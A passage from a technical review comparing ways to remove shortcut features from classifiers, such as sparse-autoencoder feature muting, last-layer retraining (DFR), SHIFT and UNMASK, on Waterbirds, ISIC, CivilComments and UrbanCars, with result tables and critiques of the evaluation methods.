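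The method trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations just before the last layer, without group labels. It then uses a small labelled set to calculate how strongly each SAE feature correlates with the presence of the shortcut. It sets the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero and passes the reconstructed activations to the unchanged last layer.

The labelled set contained 25, 50, 100 or 200 images from each of the four groups. DFR used the same numbers of images. The table gives worst-group accuracies for the smallest and largest sets, averaged over three runs.

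| Dataset and network | No repair | DFR, 25 per group | Muting, 25 per group | DFR, 200 per group | Muting, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Across all four label counts, muting beat DFR in nine of the 16 comparisons. Its advantage was largest on ISIC with ResNet-50 and few labels, where DFR made the network worse. This is probably because DFR has to fit 2,048 weights together, and 100 images are too few to fit them well. Muting only needs a rough estimate of one correlation per feature, and its results with ResNet-50 hardly changed between 25 and 200 labels per group.

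With AlexNet, retraining did better than muting once there were enough labels. On ISIC, DFR overtook muting between 50 and 100 labels per group. On Waterbirds, DFR had better worst-group accuracy than muting at every label count, and group subsampling with 200 labels per group did better still, at 72.1%. AlexNet on Waterbirds was also the case where the original network relied most heavily on the background. AlexNet may mix bird and background in a way the SAE can't separate, so muting removes too little of the background or too much of the bird.

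Ahsan and colleagues also tried muting with labelled images from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. On ISIC with ResNet-50, using 25 images from each of these two groups gave 74.3%, almost the same as using all four groups. DFR can't use such a set because training a classifier requires examples of both classes. Needing only one class is probably the method's most useful property for a hospital that has no images of malignant lesions with patches.

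The comparison's test set has only 100 images per group, so the five-point lead on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and 25 labels amounts to about five images, and the 0.2-point lead with 200 labels is too small to be meaningful. DFR also performed worse here than in its original study. It reached 83.4% on Waterbirds with 800 labelled images, while Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9% with about 500. The two studies used different test sets and original networks, but a better-tuned DFR might have won more of these comparisons.

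### How precise the muting is

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of muted features. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that the SAE stably separates shortcut features from core features. Because of this plateau, a developer doesn't need a separate validation set to choose the percentage.

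The plateau is weaker evidence that the method identifies shortcut features precisely. Because the labelled set is balanced, features for the bird should have almost no correlation with the background, but the same is true of features that are irrelevant or never active. Muting 70% of the dictionary therefore probably mutes many features unrelated to the background. Accuracy can stay high if the last layer needs only a few features to tell two classes apart. Le and colleagues found that DFR worked on ISIC after setting 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, which suggests that a few features are often enough.

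The early rise is more informative because it shows that the top-ranked features caused most of the harm. Muting an equal number of random features would test this directly. Joseph and colleagues ran this control with CLIP, but Ahsan and colleagues do not report one.

Their results table also has no row for the SAE's reconstruction with nothing muted. The last layer receives a reconstruction instead of the original activations, and this change alone might reduce the shortcut's influence. Darbinyan and colleagues suspected such an effect in their own autoencoder on Waterbirds.

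### Choosing neurons before refitting

Inspection and retraining can also be combined. MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an automated agent, examines the neurons before the last layer and picks the ones it classifies as robust. The last layer is then refitted on those neurons. This works well only if some neurons respond mainly to the core feature.

Whether removing neurons helps depends on the network. When Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the neurons most selective for the bird, a ResNet-50 improved with as few as 50 and as many as 260 of its 2,048 neurons. DINOv2 got worse, probably because its neurons differed less in what they responded to.

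DFR already makes a similar selection without anyone inspecting the neurons. Its penalty switched off the patch neurons in the ISIC network that Le and colleagues examined. To improve on DFR, an agent that reads neurons would have to find something the penalty misses or work without the balanced data DFR requires.

### What Waterbirds can show

Many of these comparisons use Waterbirds, which is useful only if the unrepaired model relies on the background. Some modern networks may not. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to use it to test how well SAEs isolate shortcuts in three pretrained vision transformers: DINOv2, a ViT trained on labels, and SigLIP, which matches images with captions as CLIP does. They trained linear classifiers, or *probes*, on the activations and scored the removal of shortcut features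 by

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{repaired}}-\text{acc}_{\text{biased}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{balanced}}-\text{acc}_{\text{biased}}} .$$

The three terms are the accuracies of a probe trained on biased data after removing shortcut features, the same kind of probe without the removal, and a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe has 70% accuracy, the balanced probe 90% and the repaired probe 85%, the repair closes 15 of the 20 points between the first two, so the score is 0.75. But if the biased probe has 95% accuracy and the balanced probe 96%, a random half-point change in the repaired probe's accuracy shifts the score by 0.5.

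Dhimoila and colleagues found that the three models did not seem to learn the shortcut, which made the score too noisy to use. They dropped the score from their evaluation and did not explain the finding. It is consistent with the results of Kuhn and colleagues, whose fine-tuned transformer already exceeded 90% accuracy in its worst group on Waterbirds.

This seems to conflict with the ablation experiments, where CLIP's worst-group accuracy before any repair was between 22% and 48%. The most likely explanation is that those experiments used CLIP zero-shot. A probe learns which species count as waterbirds from thousands of labelled images, whereas zero-shot CLIP has only the class description, and the word "waterbird" in web captions is probably associated with water as much as with the bird's shape. The image vector might therefore represent the bird well while the vector for the class description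 partly represents the background.

A poor class description can't fully explain zero-shot errors, though. Hosseini and colleagues tested three models that answer questions about images, using a prompt that defined "waterbird" by listing the species.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
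| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three did 13 to 46 points worse when the background didn't match the bird. Hosseini and colleagues caution that the artificial images may cause errors, but this alone doesn't explain the difference, because the birds in the matching groups are also pasted onto their backgrounds. LLaVA also missed 41% of the waterbirds on water, which suggests that it was biased against answering "yes" whatever the background.

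The accuracy measure Dhimoila and colleagues used may also have hidden some reliance on the background. Their score uses overall accuracy, and waterbirds on land make up only 11% of the standard Waterbirds test set, so a 20-point drop in that group would lower overall accuracy by about two points. Darbinyan and colleagues did improve DINOv2's worst-group accuracy by separating the bird from the background. Testing one CLIP model both zero-shot and with a probe, and reporting accuracy for all four groups each time, would show how much of the conflict comes from the class descriptions.

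Waterbirds is a reasonable test of whether a repair removes a known background shortcut, provided that the unrepaired network clearly relies on that shortcut. AlexNet and a ResNet-50 with standard training both do. A probe on a strong pretrained transformer may rely on it too little to leave much to repair. In zero-shot models, a gain can come from correcting how the model interprets the class name as well as from removing the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

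## When a repair depends on understanding the model

A developer can know three things about a shortcut: that the network probably has one, which image property the network uses, and which internal feature represents that property. If a classifier fails at a second hospital, its developers may know only that there is probably a shortcut. If a radiologist then points out the hospital tags on the X-rays, they also know the property. To know the internal feature, they have to identify the neuron, direction or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that responds to the tags.

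Every repair in the table requires someone to suspect a shortcut first, and the columns show what else each one requires. The last row is SHIFT, a repair for text classifiers that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

| Repair | Which property? | Which internal feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Not for training, but usually for tuning | Not needed |
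| AIM | Not needed | Not needed |
| CFKD | Not needed, but a teacher must recognise the true class | Not needed |
| DFR, Group DRO, group subsampling | Needed, as group labels | Not needed |
| Right for the Right Reasons | Needed, as marked pixels | Not needed |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Needed, as labelled examples | Needed, but a program estimates it |
| Suppressing or muting SAE features | Needed, as labelled examples | Needed, but a program selects it |
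| DIAL | Needed, as a name | Needed, but a program selects it |
| Ablating CLIP's location heads | Needed | Needed, and a person reads the descriptions |
| SpuFix | Not needed in advance | Needed, and a person judges the images |
| SHIFT | Not needed in advance | Needed, and a person judges the features |

### Choosing features without interpreting them

Several repairs use interpretability tools but don't require anyone to interpret what the tools find. The SAE repairs by Joseph and colleagues and by Ahsan and colleagues find their features by comparing images with and without the shortcut, and P-ClArC and RR-ClArC find their directions the same way. Deleting every description of what these features respond to wouldn't change the repairs. DIAL does compare features with the name of the shortcut, but leaving out that comparison made almost no difference.

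The best argument that a repair doesn't require understanding the model is that the labelled images used to select features could be used to refit the last layer instead. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this, and with enough labelled images it works well without anyone locating an internal feature.

A dictionary of features can be useful even if nobody interprets them. Muting beat DFR by a wide margin on ISIC with a ResNet-50 when there were few labelled images. The advantage probably comes from how the SAE divides up the activations, regardless of what the features mean to a person.

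### When nobody knows the shortcut

A developer who doesn't know the property can try to discover it or use a method such as Just Train Twice, which guesses the minority groups from the network's errors. Le and colleagues noted in 2023 that methods without group labels improve worst-group accuracy but do worse than methods that use them. *ExMap* combines discovery with retraining by inferring group labels from heat maps and passing them to an existing retraining method.

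Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, compared discovery with guessing from errors. The discovery method, MD-PEEL, has four steps:

1. Compare the images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about with those it classifies correctly and most confidently.
2. Caption both sets with a vision-language model, and have a language model turn the differences into hypotheses about the shortcut.
3. Edit the suspected property and measure how much the network's scores change.
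4. Retrain the network on edited images, in which the property no longer predicts the class.

The table gives worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50. UrbanCars, described below, has two shortcuts. The exact edits come from a short list of suitable operations, such as swapping the background, while a generative model produces the generated edits.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
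| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | Not available |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

MD-PEEL correctly identified the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. With exact edits it beat DFR, although it only had to choose from a list that included the correct shortcut. With generated edits it did no better than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The editing model was the weak point, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

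ShortcutProbe did better than MD-PEEL with generated edits on all three datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write in *UNMASK* that ShortcutProbe recovers directions in the activations without giving them an interpretable form. So a repair can sometimes deal with an unknown shortcut without anyone naming it. But on two versions of Spawrious, where the shortcut is the location, ShortcutProbe gained nothing, while MD-PEEL with generated edits gained 18 and 12 points.

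Discovery has worked better in text, where it is easier to define and edit a property precisely. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, works as follows:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a class, and check the association again on held-out texts.
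3. A language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The method keeps the pattern if this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated class.
4. The programs sort the training texts into groups, and DFR refits the last layer on a balanced selection.

The main test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The score is the accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. UNMASK raised the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups. The discovered groups therefore did about as well as the hand-labelled ones, although Ravuru and Srivastava took the 70.1% from the earlier paper instead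 of running both versions on the same network.

Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity words, and these six covered every identity except male and female. Groups based on single-word statistics and put through the same statistical tests reached only 68.2%, so the richer patterns helped. Checking whether the classifier used each pattern mattered less. The check excluded one pattern, and keeping it gave 70.7%, which differed from UNMASK's result by less than the variation between runs.

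No person judged the patterns, and UNMASK never examined the classifier's internal features. Its success is evidence that knowing the property helps. UNMASK also worked where guessing from errors was impractical, because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, too few for Just Train Twice.

### When there are no counterexamples

If the shortcut matches the class in every training image, the data can't be rebalanced, because no image has one without the other. Alavi cites a general result that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which property will remain reliable. Choosing between them requires information from outside that data.

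SHIFT gets it from a person's judgement of internal features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training texts. They split the activations into SAE features and estimated how much each one affected the classifier's output $m$. For a feature present in amount $f_j$, the effect of switching it off is

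$$m(x\mid f_j=0)-m(x)\;\approx\;-f_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}.$$

If a feature's activation is 2 and the output rises by 1.5 per unit of activation, switching the feature off lowers the output by about 3. Researchers can use this approximation to rank thousands of features without testing each one. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten steps. A person then looked at the influential features and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the task.

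The table shows how often each classifier's answers on balanced data matched the person's profession and how often they matched the person's gender. A gender figure of 50% means the answers matched gender no more often than chance.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
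| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result is the strongest argument for understanding a model's features. DFR could not be used because it needs counterexamples, and there were none. SHIFT with refitting still came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data.

The judgement was fairly easy, however, because gender has an obvious vocabulary and a feature that responds to it clearly has nothing to do with being a professor. A neuron that responds to a lesion in some images and a coloured patch in others would be harder to judge. Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works without advance knowledge of the shortcut, but they had chosen gender themselves and knew what to expect. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with a way of ranking features that needs less compute. It reports comparable accuracy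 with fewer features, but there too the researchers looked for features that correlated with gender.

The outside information can also come from images. CFKD uses a teacher who judges edited images, and it worked even when the shortcut matched the class perfectly. Alavi tested a similar idea with 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs and four artificial shortcuts, each matching the class 95% of the time. If the shortcuts are independent, the expected number of training images in which none of them matches the class is $8{,}000\times0.05^4=0.05$, so the training set almost certainly contains no such images.

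Worst-group accuracy was 0% with standard training, 0.2% with Just Train Twice, 34.4% with Group DRO and 43.6% with DFR, all worse than guessing. PEEL, which retrains the model on images with randomised shortcuts, reached 71.3%. It picked the properties to randomise from a prepared list of candidate edits and didn't need to find the model's internal features.

Retraining only the last layer on such images gave 19.0%. Alavi's explanation is that the network, which had started from random weights, never learned to represent the animals. Switching off shortcut features would probably not have helped either, because the network had little core information to use instead.

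### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, but real images can have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut often makes it rely more on the others. They built two test sets to study this.

In the first, UrbanCars, a model classifies cars as urban, such as sedans, or country, such as trucks. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class. Only 10 per class (0.25%) have both a background and an object that conflict with the car's type.

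Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects those doubly conflicting images, so it can hide a trade-off between the two shortcuts. Li and colleagues therefore also measure two gaps, which are the drops in accuracy from the training mix to images where only the background conflicts and to images where only the object does. If accuracy is 95% on the training mix and 80% when only the background conflicts, the background gap is 15 points.

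The second test set, ImageNet-W, is a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a transparent Chinese watermark on every picture. Many training images of cartons have such a watermark but no validation images of cartons do, so ordinary testing would not reveal that a model relies on it. Adding the watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points.

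The carton shortcut probably explains only part of the ResNet-50's drop, because the average predicted probability of "carton" rose by just 7.6 points. The watermark may also contribute by obscuring the object, since it lies across the middle of the picture. Accuracy on cartons is a cleaner measure of the shortcut, and the watermark raised it by 40 points. Even zero-shot CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points, perhaps because their web training images of cartons also had watermarks.

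One ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture. Adding a watermark to carton images raised its accuracy on them by 52 points, compared with 40 for the network without this repair. That fits the Whac-A-Mole account, but the difference is only six of the 50 carton images. The repaired network also lost less accuracy overall when the watermark was added (17.3 points).

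Li and colleagues' own repair, Last Layer Ensemble, combines several last layers and uses altered images for each known shortcut. It needs a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. In a later comparison in *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), it reached 72.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while Group DRO reached 68.9% and DFR reached 66.2%.

Alavi offers another explanation for the trade-off. In a simplified linear model, a cue counts towards the correct class when it matches that class and against it when it conflicts. If the core feature has strength $s_{\text{core}}$ and shortcut $j$ has strength $s_j$, the network is right when

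$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\ \text{matches}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{conflicts}}s_j>0,$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that remain after the repair. The table gives $M$ for a car of strength 3, a background of strength 4 and an object of strength 2.

| Image | No repair | Object removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Only the object conflicts | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
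| Only the background conflicts | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Both conflict | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the object makes the network fail on images where only the background conflicts, because a matching object no longer offsets the background. The background's strength is still 4, so a wider background gap doesn't prove that the network has come to rely on the background more. The worst case, however, improves from −3 to −1. If only the background is removed, the network classifies all four kinds of image correctly, because the car outweighs the object.

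Alavi found the same pattern in photographs after adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Repairing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label. Repairing the watermark shortcut lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, 85.8% with the watermark repair, and 98.2% with both. On UrbanCars, Just Train Twice closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

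Real networks follow the additive rule only approximately. In the experiment with four shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes went in the predicted direction, but groups that should have stayed the same lost 8.5 points. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that combining a strong and a weak shortcut may make a network rely less on the strong one, but leaves the question of how they interact open. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and ran experiments, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

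These repairs require a good list of properties, and an incomplete list can lower accuracy on some images. In a network with eight shortcuts, repairing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four conflicted. The shortcuts were also hard to detect one at a time, because the other seven usually kept the network's answer the same when one was changed. Counting changed answers detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score detected all eight.

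Internal features may help when different images have different shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) found that a separate internal intervention for each group of images that share a shortcut was generally more effective than one intervention for the whole dataset.

### When a feature is legitimate for some classes

A timestamp is a shortcut for "tench" but reasonable evidence for "digital clock". RR-ClArC and SpuFix can correct one class at a time, while projecting the feature out affects both classes. Someone who knows the task has to decide which classes the feature is legitimate evidence for.

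Last-layer retraining could also treat the classes differently, because each class has its own weights. But it would need suitable images, such as tench with and without timestamps. A person who recognises the timestamp feature could correct the "tench" score without collecting those images. The direct comparisons between interpretability-based repairs and retraining did not test this case, so it is unclear how much work correcting the score this way would save.

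Correlation with the label isn't enough to tell a shortcut from a legitimate feature. Ravuru and Srivastava showed this with classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. UNMASK found ten word patterns in each of two datasets that strongly predicted the label, but most were the sentiment words that define the task. Thirteen patterns appeared often enough to test by rewriting the texts, and none counted as a shortcut.

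The classifier may still have used sentiment words, because the rewriting had to preserve the sentiment and so probably replaced one positive word with another. The requirement to preserve the label, which a language model enforced, protected the legitimate features. The experiment used one training run of one model and did not include a feature that was legitimate for one class and a shortcut for another.

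### Checking that a repair worked

High worst-group accuracy doesn't show that a network has stopped using a shortcut, because the core feature may merely outweigh it. Wang and Lu compare the network's predictions with those for a copy of the image without the shortcut. If $d$ is the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, the remaining influence is

$$\text{residual}=\frac{d(p_{\text{repaired}},\,p_{\text{without shortcut}})}{d(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{without shortcut}})} .$$

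On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the residual fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. Wang and Lu's own method, Evidence Reset, reached 93.8% with a residual of 0.14.

These results suggest that DFR leaves much of the background's influence in place, but the measure has problems. By this definition, the unrepaired network should score exactly 1, not 0.89. DFR could also get a high residual because its new last layer changes how confident the network is in general. Wang and Lu also trained Evidence Reset to match the predictions without the shortcut, so the measure favours it.

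Their evidence about where to intervene is more useful. They ran the model on an image containing the shortcut and, one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the shortcut's location with those from the matching image without it. Suppose removing the background from the image lowers a score from 5 to 1. If replacing the background's activations at one layer lowers the score from 5 to 2, that replacement achieves three quarters of the effect.

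The replacement typically stopped working 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the shortcut's influence had spread to other locations, so a local correction in a late layer could miss it. The best early correction beat the best late one by 6 to 9 points in worst-group accuracy. Knowing where the network carries the shortcut helps, but Evidence Reset also needs an outline of the shortcut in every image, even after training.

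A repair also has to hold for shortcuts that nobody has tested. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a network avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones. Alavi gives a bound on the error after listed edits, which applies to any network. Apart from allowances for sampling error, it is

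$$\text{error after edits}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+\max_t\frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\delta_t},$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the share of predictions that edit $t$ changes, and $\delta_t$ is an upper estimate of how often the edit wrongly alters the true class. With an ordinary error of 2%, 5% changed predictions and 6% bad edits, the bound is about 7.3%. It doesn't cover properties outside the list, or images in which a shortcut consistently points to the wrong class.

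Inspecting internal features might reveal a shortcut that is missing from the list. But most people in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did not reject contaminated networks after seeing explanations, so finding no suspicious features is weak evidence that a repair will hold. Finding one is more useful because it suggests another edit to test.
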